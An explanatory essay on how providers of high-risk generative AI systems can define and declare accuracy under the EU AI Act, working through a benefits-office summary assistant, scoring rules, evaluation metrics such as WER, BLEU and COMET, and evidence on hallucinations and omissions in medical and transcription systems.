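# What Declared Accuracy Can Mean for Open-Ended Generative AI Systems

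## What does the law require providers to declare?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems are high-risk because their use is on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Others are part of regulated products, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Act requires whoever puts a high-risk AI system on the market to state its accuracy, and the metric used, in the document that goes with the system. Such a statement is an accuracy declaration, meaning a performance level with the metric and the conditions of measurement.

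A declaration of accuracy is easy to picture for some systems. A tumour classifier, for example, classifies a scan as either tumour or no tumour. Its maker can run it on a few thousand scans with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and print the results on the label. They might show that the classifier finds 95 of every 100 tumours and gives 4 false alarms per 100 healthy scans (these figures are invented, but real ones would look similar).

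An assistant that reads a housing benefit applicant's file and drafts a case summary for the official who will decide the claim is an open-ended generative system. It produces new text rather than choosing from a fixed list of outputs, and two quite different summaries of the same file can both be good. A buyer who saw "93% accurate" on the label would not know what the 93% referred to. It could be the share of sentences that agree with the file, or the share of summaries that an official would sign without changes. The first figure would miss omissions, such as a medical certificate that the summary left out, and the second depends on how carefully the official reads. The maker could put either figure on the label, as long as it explains which one it is.

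### Accuracy as a share of correct answers

In machine learning, accuracy is narrowly defined as the number of correct answers divided by the total number of answers. Even for a classifier, this measure can mislead badly, and the standard example is a rare disease. James Davenport, who convenes one of the European working groups that write technical standards for AI, gives a version with numbers in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (2025). Suppose 1% of people have a certain cancer. Test A always answers "no cancer". Test B flags every real case and also 2% of healthy people.

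If 10,000 people take both tests and 100 of them have the cancer, Test A, which involves no examination of the patient, is wrong about those 100 and right about the other 9,900, so its accuracy is 99%. Test B finds all 100 but raises a false alarm for 198 of the 9,900 healthy people, so its accuracy is lower, at 98.02%.

A single average combines two kinds of error, and healthy people are so numerous that their results largely determine it. Separate figures show that Test A finds none of the cancers and Test B finds all of them. Before buying Test B, a hospital would also want to know what share of its alarms are real, which is only about a third (100 of 298).

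*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with a real skin cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". The paper notes that a system which always predicts no melanoma could score about as well across the whole population. It adds that plain accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight. A provider that chooses this metric is therefore making a judgement about risk. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had objected to the draft law on similar grounds in early 2022. Shrishak (2023) wrote in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request* that a cancer diagnosis system with high "accuracy" can still have a false negative rate that proves fatal.

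Most sentences in a benefit file's summary give routine details, such as name, address and date of application. An assistant that gets all of those right but gets the one sentence about a disability wrong would still score well on a count of correct sentences.

### Who declares what, and to whom

The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the housing example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer, though an office that built its own assistant could be both.

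The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system, including its context and conditions. The instructions for use are the document in which the provider informs the deployer. The definition of intended purpose, which appears alongside *Recital 74* of the AI Act, covers the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as the instructions and the technical documentation. Claims in a brochure therefore count even if they go beyond the manual, so a provider cannot easily sell a system for one use and test it for a narrower one.

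Article 15(3) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state the systems' levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under paragraph 1, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

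*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out what those instructions must contain. Under Article 13(3)(b), the provider must state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", against which it has tested and validated the system "and which can be expected". The figure is therefore both a past test result and a forecast for the deployer's own work. The provider must also list any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected level. For the summary assistant, these might include handwritten documents, files in a second language or very long files.

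The same list requires performance for specific persons or groups, and information about the input and test data, only "when appropriate". This qualifier matters because a deployer who knows the score but nothing about the test files has little means of judging whether the score will hold in its own office. However, Article 13(2) requires the information to be complete, correct and clear, so a provider that leaves out a damaging condition would have difficulty defending the omission.

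Authorities get a fuller account than deployers do. The provider must also keep technical documentation, whose minimum contents are in *Annex IV*, as the European Commission publishes it. Accuracy comes up there in several places:

- Point 2(b) covers the expected output of the system and its "output quality", a phrase that suits generated text rather better than "accuracy" does.
- Point 2(g) covers the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and the test logs and reports, which the responsible persons must date and sign.
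- Under point 3 the provider gives the overall expected level of accuracy in relation to the intended purpose, and the degrees of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is to be used.
- Under point 4 the provider explains why its performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system.

Point 4 may be the most important of these for open-ended systems, since so much depends on whether the metric fits the task. Yet the explanation it requires is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess certain products before sale. Article 13 does not require providers to explain their choice of metric to the deployer. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV items in a simplified form, and a 2026 amendment extended that option to slightly larger companies.

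Recital 74 is part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. In it, the legislators urge providers to communicate expected performance in a way that is easy to understand and free of "misleading statements". They also refer to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments as a model for trustworthy measurement. The comparison is limited because the error in a case summary has no agreed unit, such as the grams used for a shop scale.

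### Reaching a level and declaring it

Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires the system to be accurate enough, while paragraph 3 separately requires the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions. A provider that truthfully declares that its assistant misstates an important fact in every third summary has complied with paragraph 3 but has very probably breached paragraph 1. If the assistant is excellent but its instructions give no accuracy figure, the provider has breached paragraph 3 even though the system satisfies paragraph 1.

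The Act sets no numerical threshold for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Recital 74 ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but there is little other guidance. Writing in April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or case law to help determine it. They divide the evaluation of a system into four choices: which metrics to select, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and where to set the acceptance threshold. The first three shape the figure that a provider declares. Article 15(3) does not require the provider to also declare the threshold used to decide whether that figure is good enough.

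The provider initially makes all four choices, and it also writes the intended purpose against which others will judge them. Doctors already share views about what rate of missed tumours is tolerable, which limits the freedom of a tumour classifier's provider. It's much less clear what shared view would limit the provider of a summary assistant.

### The Commission's wider definition

The European Commission defines accuracy more broadly than the share of correct answers, which leaves providers of open-ended systems little room to argue that Article 15 of the Act fits their systems poorly and that they have nothing to declare. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those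 who follow it are presumed to conform with the law. For the standards on accuracy, the Commission defines the term as an AI system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which has a more limited meaning and is one possible metric among several.

Drafting a case summary is a task, so under this definition a summary assistant has an accuracy like any other system. On the wider reading, a provider that declared "99%" for Test A in the rare disease example would be declaring the wrong thing, because the test cannot detect cancer whatever its score.

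The same breadth, however, makes the duty vague. To declare a level of capability, the provider has to define what it means to perform the task well. For a case summary, that could include agreement with the file, completeness, a sensible order of importance and neutral wording. These can conflict, since a longer summary leaves out less but gives the official more to check. Two providers could pick different components, both declare "accuracy", and both be within the definition. Davenport concludes that standards need a list of tasks as well as a list of metrics, and the draft standards attempt one. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a regulation think tank, also attributes the central difficulty of implementing the Act to the great range of techniques and uses that one text has to cover. Shrishak called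 an almost identical definition in the Commission's first request, of May 2023, "a step in the right direction", but still found the word "accuracy" misleading.

The Act itself does not define accuracy. The Commission defined it for the purposes of the standards, in a decision addressed to CEN and CENELEC, so a court could in principle read Article 15 differently. That seems unlikely, because the definition closely follows the Act's own emphasis on intended purpose, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

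### Which systems fall under the duty

Only high-risk AI systems are subject to a direct legal requirement on accuracy, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and public services. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, if that product needs a third-party assessment before sale. A tumour classifier would normally qualify under the medical device rules. A chatbot that helps people write emails meets neither condition, so its provider need not declare any accuracy under Article 15.

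General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models on which most writing assistants run, have separate rules. Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give this documentation to authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. For models in that category, Annex XI also requires details of evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results. None of these rules requires the provider to declare the model's accuracy in a particular use. The provider reports results from tests it chose itself, and does not have to state how accurate a benefits office can expect the model to be when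 summarising files.

Article 15 applies once somebody turns a general-purpose model into a system with a high-risk use. The legislators plainly expected this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and the Council (2026), which amended the Act, lists the types of system that assessment bodies can apply to assess, and the list has a code for generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models.

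The summary assistant may or may not be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits. But Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a preparatory task, unless they profile people. A provider could argue that a summary only prepares the official's decision, though an applicant could answer that the summary may be all the official reads. The provider's argument becomes very hard to defend if the assistant also recommends approval or refusal. A provider that relies on the exemption does not have to declare accuracy, but it must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. The Commission has drafted guidelines on classification, and its consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm tracker *AI Act* by Arendt.

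An organisation can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a benefits office that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system and has to measure and declare its accuracy. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council strengthened the office's position by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These obligations do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An office that ignored such a clause would have to produce its accuracy figures without the original provider's help.

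### When the duty starts

Providers do not yet have to make these declarations. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. An amendment postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. Work written before the amendment uses the old dates. Davenport's slides give August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected fines for breaches of the high-risk requirements from August 2027.

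Late standards were one of the main reasons for the change. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the accuracy standard was still in development.

The amendment could also narrow the duty for products before that duty takes effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. Medical device law is a candidate, so the maker of the tumour classifier may declare accuracy mainly under that law.

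Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. Providers of generative systems often replace the underlying model, which would presumably count as a significant change, though the regulation does not settle this. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits office's assistant, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

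## What does an accuracy figure state when the possible outputs are unlimited?

Once the summary assistant falls under Article 15, its provider must state an accuracy figure in the instructions for use. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about general-purpose AI in policing, hold that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs". The developers of a narrow system decide what counts as correct when they define its task, but a language model can phrase one fact in countless valid ways and will attempt any task someone describes.

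A provider can estimate the assistant's accuracy without listing every summary it might write. The provider can draw a sample of files, run the assistant on them, score each summary and take the mean, much as a pollster estimates the average opinion of millions of voters from a few thousand interviews. The number of possible summaries doesn't enter the calculation. Most of the difficulty is in finding the rule the provider needs, one that can score any summary the assistant produces.

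### An average over inputs and outputs

The quantity that the provider estimates is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\ [\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Here x is an input, such as one applicant's file with the request to summarise it. P is the use population, meaning the inputs the system will receive in its declared use, in their real proportions. M is the system, and y is an output. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can produce a different summary on each run. M(x) is all the summaries the system might produce for file x, each with its probability. The score s(x, y) grades summary y of file x from 0 to 1. E means "average". So A is the average score over the summaries the system might produce for a file, averaged again over the files it will receive.

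*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) supplies the statistical basis by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population and taking the mean score over that population as the quantity to estimate. Each observed score is the model's average score on that question plus a random part that depends on the particular answer it gave. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores shrinks the random part. The sample mean can still differ from the population mean, and a test set can misrepresent real use, but neither problem is caused by outputs being unlimited.

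### The same outputs at 98%, 95% and 70%

Suppose the assistant summarises 100 files and each summary contains 20 claims, where a claim is a single checkable statement. Checkers compare the claims with the files and find that 40 of the 2,000 are false. The false claims appear in 30 summaries, 5 of which contain a serious error, meaning one that could change the decision on the benefit.

| What s(x, y) measures | Calculation | A |
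|---|---|---|
| Share of the summary's claims that are true | 1,960 / 2,000 | 98% |
| 1 if the summary has no serious error, otherwise 0 | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| 1 if the summary has no false claim at all, otherwise 0 | 70 / 100 | 70% |

All of these are valid values of A, and they differ only because the scoring rule changed. An office that wants to know how often its staff will have to correct something needs the 70% figure. If it is worried about wrong decisions, the 95% figure is closer to what it needs, provided it and the provider agree on what "serious" means.

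Much of the gap between 98% and 70% comes from length. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, a 20-claim summary would be error-free about 67% of the time and a 10-claim summary about 82% of the time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect amalgamation. Ten easy sums graded all-or-nothing make a harder item than one, though the arithmetic is no harder. A provider could therefore raise its response-level figure by making the summaries shorter.

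*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-generated clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, counting false or unsupported claims that the system presented as fact. That rate would allow a declared accuracy of 98.5% per sentence. They also judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management, which a per-sentence figure does not show.

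*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 responses from a system that advises clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators found that 83% of the responses fully addressed the clinical issues, 97% addressed them fully or "mostly", and 99% put the advice in a sensible order of priority. Hallucinations appeared in 3.4%. The provider could truthfully declare 83%, 97% or 99%, depending on which measure it chose.

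### What has to be fixed before A has a value

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, use one template for evaluations of generative AI: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. They say evaluators often leave one or more of these terms vague. For A, the provider has to decide five things.

- The use population. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of a search assistant whose makers want to know how often it produces stereotypes. If they test it with prompts that people wrote to provoke stereotypes, they will vastly overestimate the rate in ordinary use. The US standards institute separates two quantities here. In NIST's *New Report* (2026), "benchmark accuracy" is performance on one fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A is of the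 generalised kind, with the declared use as its universe.
- The configuration and version of the system, including the model, the prompt, any search tool and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Miller works through a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. At the normal temperature its mean score is 67%. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, and the mean becomes 75%.
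- The unit judged: a claim, a response or a whole conversation.
- The scoring rule, including who applies it and what they can see. In the African study, evaluators marked the system wrong for flagging a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, because the clinic was in Nairobi, at an altitude of about 1,800 metres. An evaluator who did not know the location might have let the warning pass.
- The treatment of abstentions, the cases in which the system declines to answer. Suppose the assistant received 110 files and declined 10 of them. Leaving those out gives the 70% in the table. Counting them as failures gives 64%, and counting them as acceptable gives 73%.

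Once these points are settled, the declaration reads: "When version 3.2 summarises typed files of up to 40 pages, 95% of its summaries are free of errors that could change a decision, as judged by two benefits officers with access to the file. Files the system declined are excluded." This is clumsier than "95% accurate", but a deployer could check it.

### Where "correct" is hard to define

Having several correct answers is less of a problem than Relins and Birks suggest, because the formula doesn't require a single right output. A judge who checks answers against the file can give full marks to both "rent of €640 a month" and "rent of €7,680 a year", though a rule that compares the wording with one stored answer may mark one of them wrong.

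Contested questions are harder to score. Suppose the file leaves open whether an applicant and her lodger form one household, and two of three experienced officials accept the summary's wording. The summary scores 1 under majority rule, two thirds if the score is the share of officials who approve, and 0 if approval must be unanimous. The provider could also drop contested files from the test, which would leave only the easy ones. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a familiar problem in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts. They want evaluators to define the concept before designing any scoring procedure, and to let people with different stakes debate the definition. Those people may never agree, but a deployer could then see which definition the provider used.

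Advice and drafted text, such as "Ask the applicant for a more recent medical report", are often neither true nor false. A provider can still ask qualified people whether the advice is good, as the African study did, and average their verdicts. A is then an approval rate, which depends on the judges as well as the system.

Omissions may matter more than any of these. Suppose 12 of the 100 summaries leave out a fact that the official needed, and 8 of those 12 contain no false claim. The 98%, 95% and 70% figures don't change. If a summary must also be complete to pass, the 70% drops to 62%. To apply that rule, someone has to write down what a good summary of each test file must contain.

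The medical evidence suggests that this work is worth the effort. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses real cases that physicians had sent to specialists for advice, and it scores harm from omissions as well as from wrong recommendations. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports the results for 20 language models and 4 clinical tools. Recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a declaration covering only false statements would have missed.

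Counting omissions can also reverse a ranking. In *IatroBench* (2026), where a language model scored the answers, GPT-5.2 did much better than Mistral Large on harm from what the answers contained (0.09 against 0.61, lower being better) but worse on harm from what they left out (1.13 against 0.86). A small study of intensive care records, *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models*, illustrates the incentive to say less, though its models are now long out of date. Llama 2 and ChatGPT produced no hallucinations, while GPT-4 produced four, which the researchers attributed to the weaker models stating fewer facts. The review *Large language models in healthcare* lists clinically consequential omission as a type of hallucination, so two providers may both publish a "hallucination rate" but count different things.

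An answer can also mislead even if, as Relins and Birks put it, "no single element" of it is wrong. A summary might correctly report that the applicant missed two appointments but leave out that he was in hospital on both days. Claim-by-claim scoring would give this summary 100%. Only a judge who has read the file and considers the summary as a whole will notice the omission, and two such judges may disagree about how misleading it is.

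The formula assumes that inputs come from a population that exists independently of the system, and in a conversation this assumption can fail. If the assistant misstates the applicant's income in its first reply and the official then asks whether that income is below the limit, the second input already contains the mistake. The second reply may follow correctly from the wrong figure. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 conversations on deliberately difficult legal, medical, research and coding questions. Hallucinations increased in later turns as early errors carried forward, and the rate stayed near 30% even for the leading models of the time with web search. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) documents that models in long conversations also lose track of minor instructions given early on. For the benefits office, such an instruction might be to keep medical details out of the summary.

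A provider can fix the formula by treating the whole conversation as the unit, so that x is the user's situation and aims and y is everything that follows. The provider then needs people, or simulated people, to play the user, and must also state their habits as a condition in the declaration.

### Four choices, with melanoma and with free text

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used melanoma detection to work through their four choices, partly because it is a simple case. Each test image has a label that developers accept as correct, so they can score a system by counting how often its output matches the label. The researchers expect the same choices to arise elsewhere "in more complex forms", as they do with free text.

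A developer choosing metrics for a melanoma detector can use recall, the share of melanomas it finds, to track missed cases, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real, to track false alarms. The developer can weight a missed melanoma more heavily than a false alarm, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weight assumes one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. No closed list of errors exists for free text, so the provider has to write one, covering false claims, omissions, misleading emphasis and whatever else matters in the use, and then rank the errors by severity. The 95% in the running example depends on which errors the provider counted as "serious". If it had also counted errors that only delay a decision, the figure would be lower for the same summaries.

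Developers often merge precision and recall into one number, the F-score, which hides the kind of error a system tends to make. Free text can be scored on more dimensions, and a system that leads on one may trail on another. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* compared five systems on 50 clinical scenarios. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, but reviewers rated only 8.0% of its responses completely comprehensive. For a competitor, HopeAI, the figures were 5.3% and 32.7%. Which of the two is more accurate depends on how the measures are weighted. CERRE accepts that completeness, and even speed, can be part of accuracy in the Commission's wide sense, and recommends reporting several complementary metrics. That seems right for free text, because a deployer couldn't work out the separate results from a merged score.

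In melanoma detection, the main worry is whether the test images represent the patients, for instance across combinations of sex, age and ethnicity. Free text has the same problem and is also more expensive to retest. A developer can use the same biopsy results to test every later version of a detector, but a judgement about a summary applies only to that summary. When the provider updates the model, the assistant writes 100 new summaries and somebody has to judge them. This gives providers a strong reason to hand the judging to another language model, which makes errors of its own.

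*Setting thresholds.* Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that a detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should beat dermatologists, while one that supplements a family doctor might do less well and still be useful. CERRE proposes average human accuracy as a general floor, or the accuracy of an established non-AI system if that is higher. When the output is free text, the human baseline has to be judged too. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports ratings of both physician-written and generated versions of the notes used when emergency doctors pass a patient on. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians' notes averaged 4.90 for correctness and 4.16 for completeness, and the generated notes averaged 4.52 and 4.00. Those results date from 2024, and current models may well do better. CERRE's floor does not settle what should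 happen when a system beats the doctors on completeness but does worse on correctness. Where no accepted metric exists, CERRE asks whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its users, which would mean deciding case by case.

### One bounded task or a profile of many

The dispute over whether any test can measure a system's general ability is older than ChatGPT. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compared tests of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. Any test is a finite collection that somebody assembled for particular reasons, so a score on it cannot support a claim about understanding language in general. Raji and colleagues did not object to tests of narrowly defined, practical tasks such as speech recognition. Their objection to general tests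 concerns construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading when construct validity is low.

On this view, accuracy has a meaning only for a bounded task, so the task's limits need to be defined. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) borrows the operational design domain from automated driving. This is a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. For a car, these might be motorways in dry weather, while the summary assistant's would be certain kinds of file, certain languages and a maximum length.

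Relins and Birks doubt that a boundary of this sort helps, because they consider a system built on a general-purpose model to be general-purpose however narrow its packaging. That may be a sensible rule for deciding how much scrutiny a system deserves, but the summary assistant still has an A. Once the provider fixes the population, the configuration and the scoring rule, the average exists whatever model runs underneath. Their stronger point is that findings from one deployment generalise poorly to another, so each deployment needs its own evidence. They also describe evaluation methods for specific policing tasks as "a concrete and achievable standard", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that accuracy is unquantifiable. The boundary still has a practical weakness, because officials can type anything into a text box and will ask the assistant for things that the provider never tested.

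The alternative is to declare a profile, with a separate figure for each of many tasks. *Hy-MultiTurn* offers some support for this. Across its six dimensions of conversational skill, the rank correlations between pairs of dimensions ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, so a model's rank on one dimension was often a poor guide to its rank on another. An average alone would hide this. But a long list of test scores does not establish general competence. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) holds that capability benchmarks cannot characterise broader abilities even in aggregate.

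Zhou and colleagues agree with much of that criticism. They note that an average of 79.8% on a mathematics competition is almost no help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem, and they found that many benchmarks demand abilities other than those their designers meant to test. Their own profile rates each task on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and rates each model's ability on the same scales. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has level 2. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, the demand ratings predicted success on new items better than black-box predictors did, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. This is the best evidence that a profile can be informative about tasks beyond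 the tests used to build it. However, Zhou and colleagues leave interactive and subjective evaluation for later work, and much of what a drafting assistant does has to be evaluated in those ways.

For a high-risk system, the bounded view fits the law better because Article 15 ties accuracy to an intended purpose. A profile becomes useful when that purpose contains several tasks. The overall A is then the average of the task figures, weighted by each task's share of use. Suppose the assistant scores 95% on summaries and 60% on questions about benefit law. If nine requests in ten are for summaries, the provider can declare 91.5%. An office that splits its requests equally between the two tasks would get 77.5% from the same system, but it can calculate this only if it has the figures for both tasks.

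## What do task-specific metrics measure, and where do they work?

Besides summarising files, the benefits office might want its assistant to transcribe recorded interviews, translate foreign payslips, write small programs that check income calculations, and advise officials on what to do next. The scoring rule s(x, y) is different for each task. Someone transcribing a recording has almost no choice of words, someone translating a payslip has some, and someone giving advice has a great deal.

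### Counting matching words

The oldest metrics compare the output with a reference answer, such as a professional translation. A reference might read, "The applicant does not work and pays rent of €640," which is ten words if €640 counts as one.

Word error rate (WER), the usual metric for transcription, is the smallest number of word changes that separates the output from the reference, divided by the reference's length:

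$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of dropped words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the reference. A lower score is better.

BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures what share of the output's word sequences also occur in a reference translation. It calculates this share separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE is a family of similar metrics for summaries. The simplest version is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output.

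Suppose the system writes €940 instead of €640. One word in ten is wrong, so WER is 10%. For BLEU, 9 of 10 single words match, 8 of 9 pairs, 7 of 8 triples and 6 of 7 runs of four:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{1/4} = 0.6^{1/4} \approx 0.88$$

People usually multiply this by 100. The table adds an output that drops the "not" and a harmless paraphrase.

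| Output | WER | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant does not work and pays rent of €940 | 10% | 88 | 90% |
| The applicant does work and pays rent of €640 | 10% | 67 | 90% |
| She has no job and her rent is €640 | 70% | 0 | 30% |

The paraphrase is the only one of the three that would lead an official to the right decision, and it gets by far the worst scores. (BLEU software usually adds a small correction so that a lone sentence does not score exactly zero, and evaluators normally compute BLEU over a whole test set. Neither changes the order here.)

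### Transcription and invented speech

A transcription metric should penalise paraphrases, because the task is to write down the words the speaker said. If a system has a declared WER of 5%, a deployer can therefore expect staff to make about one correction per 20 spoken words on audio like the test audio. The figure does not show which words will need correcting, and a missing "um" counts as much as a missing "not".

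WER is also a poor measure of invented text. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. If we assume that each clip had 20 words and each invention 10, the inventions would raise WER by only half a percentage point.

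Longer recordings give the system more chances to invent something. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added, in German, "My wife, whom I loved so much."

Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings with long pauses. That led later researchers to test Whisper on audio with no speech in it at all. WER can't be computed there, because the correct transcript is empty and N is zero, so they count the share of recordings for which the system writes anything. For one model, Whisper large-v3, the results are all over the place:

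- 40.3% in a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues, which *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites.
- 86.88% on the test set that Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activations.
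- 99.97% on a collection of city sounds in *Calm-Whisper* (2025), where a recogniser of a different type managed 13.52%.

A provider could truthfully declare any of the three for the unmodified model. The kind of invention also matters, because an invented sentence about a spouse in an interview transcript might affect a claim, while a stray "so" is a nuisance. In the *Calm-Whisper* test, more than half of the recordings were transcribed as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the inventions were longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words).

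Newer recognisers have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (August 2026) reported that four of them produced text for between 25% and 36% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. Developers have also trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults may persist in those systems after Whisper is no longer used.

### Translation

Most sentences have several good translations, so researchers looked for metrics that tolerate paraphrase. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference and combines the similarities into one score. "Job" would get credit for being close to "work". COMET is a learned metric, a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict a rating from the source text, the translation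 and the reference. Neither method dependably catches an error in the rent, because €640 and €940 occur in much the same contexts.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares such metrics with human judgement every year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) covers 16 language pairs with about 20 translation systems each, using difficult passages chosen by the organisers. It reports how well each metric agreed with human raters on which of two systems was better, and on which of two translations of the same passage was better. The agreement scores are averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations, and 1 would be perfect agreement.

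| Metric | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as scorer | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 (word similarity, like BERTScore) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| A control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The control has no access to the source text, so it can detect a mistranslation only by luck. On single passages, it still did about as well as GPT-4.1 and not much worse than the best metric. The metrics are reasonably good for choosing between systems, which is what researchers mostly want from them, but they hardly help an official decide whether one translated payslip is accurate.

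COMET did poorly partly because some developers train their translation systems to score well on metrics like it. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems probably trained this way, COMET's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. They warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. A provider that trained its system to score well on COMET could declare an excellent COMET score without having improved the translations very much.

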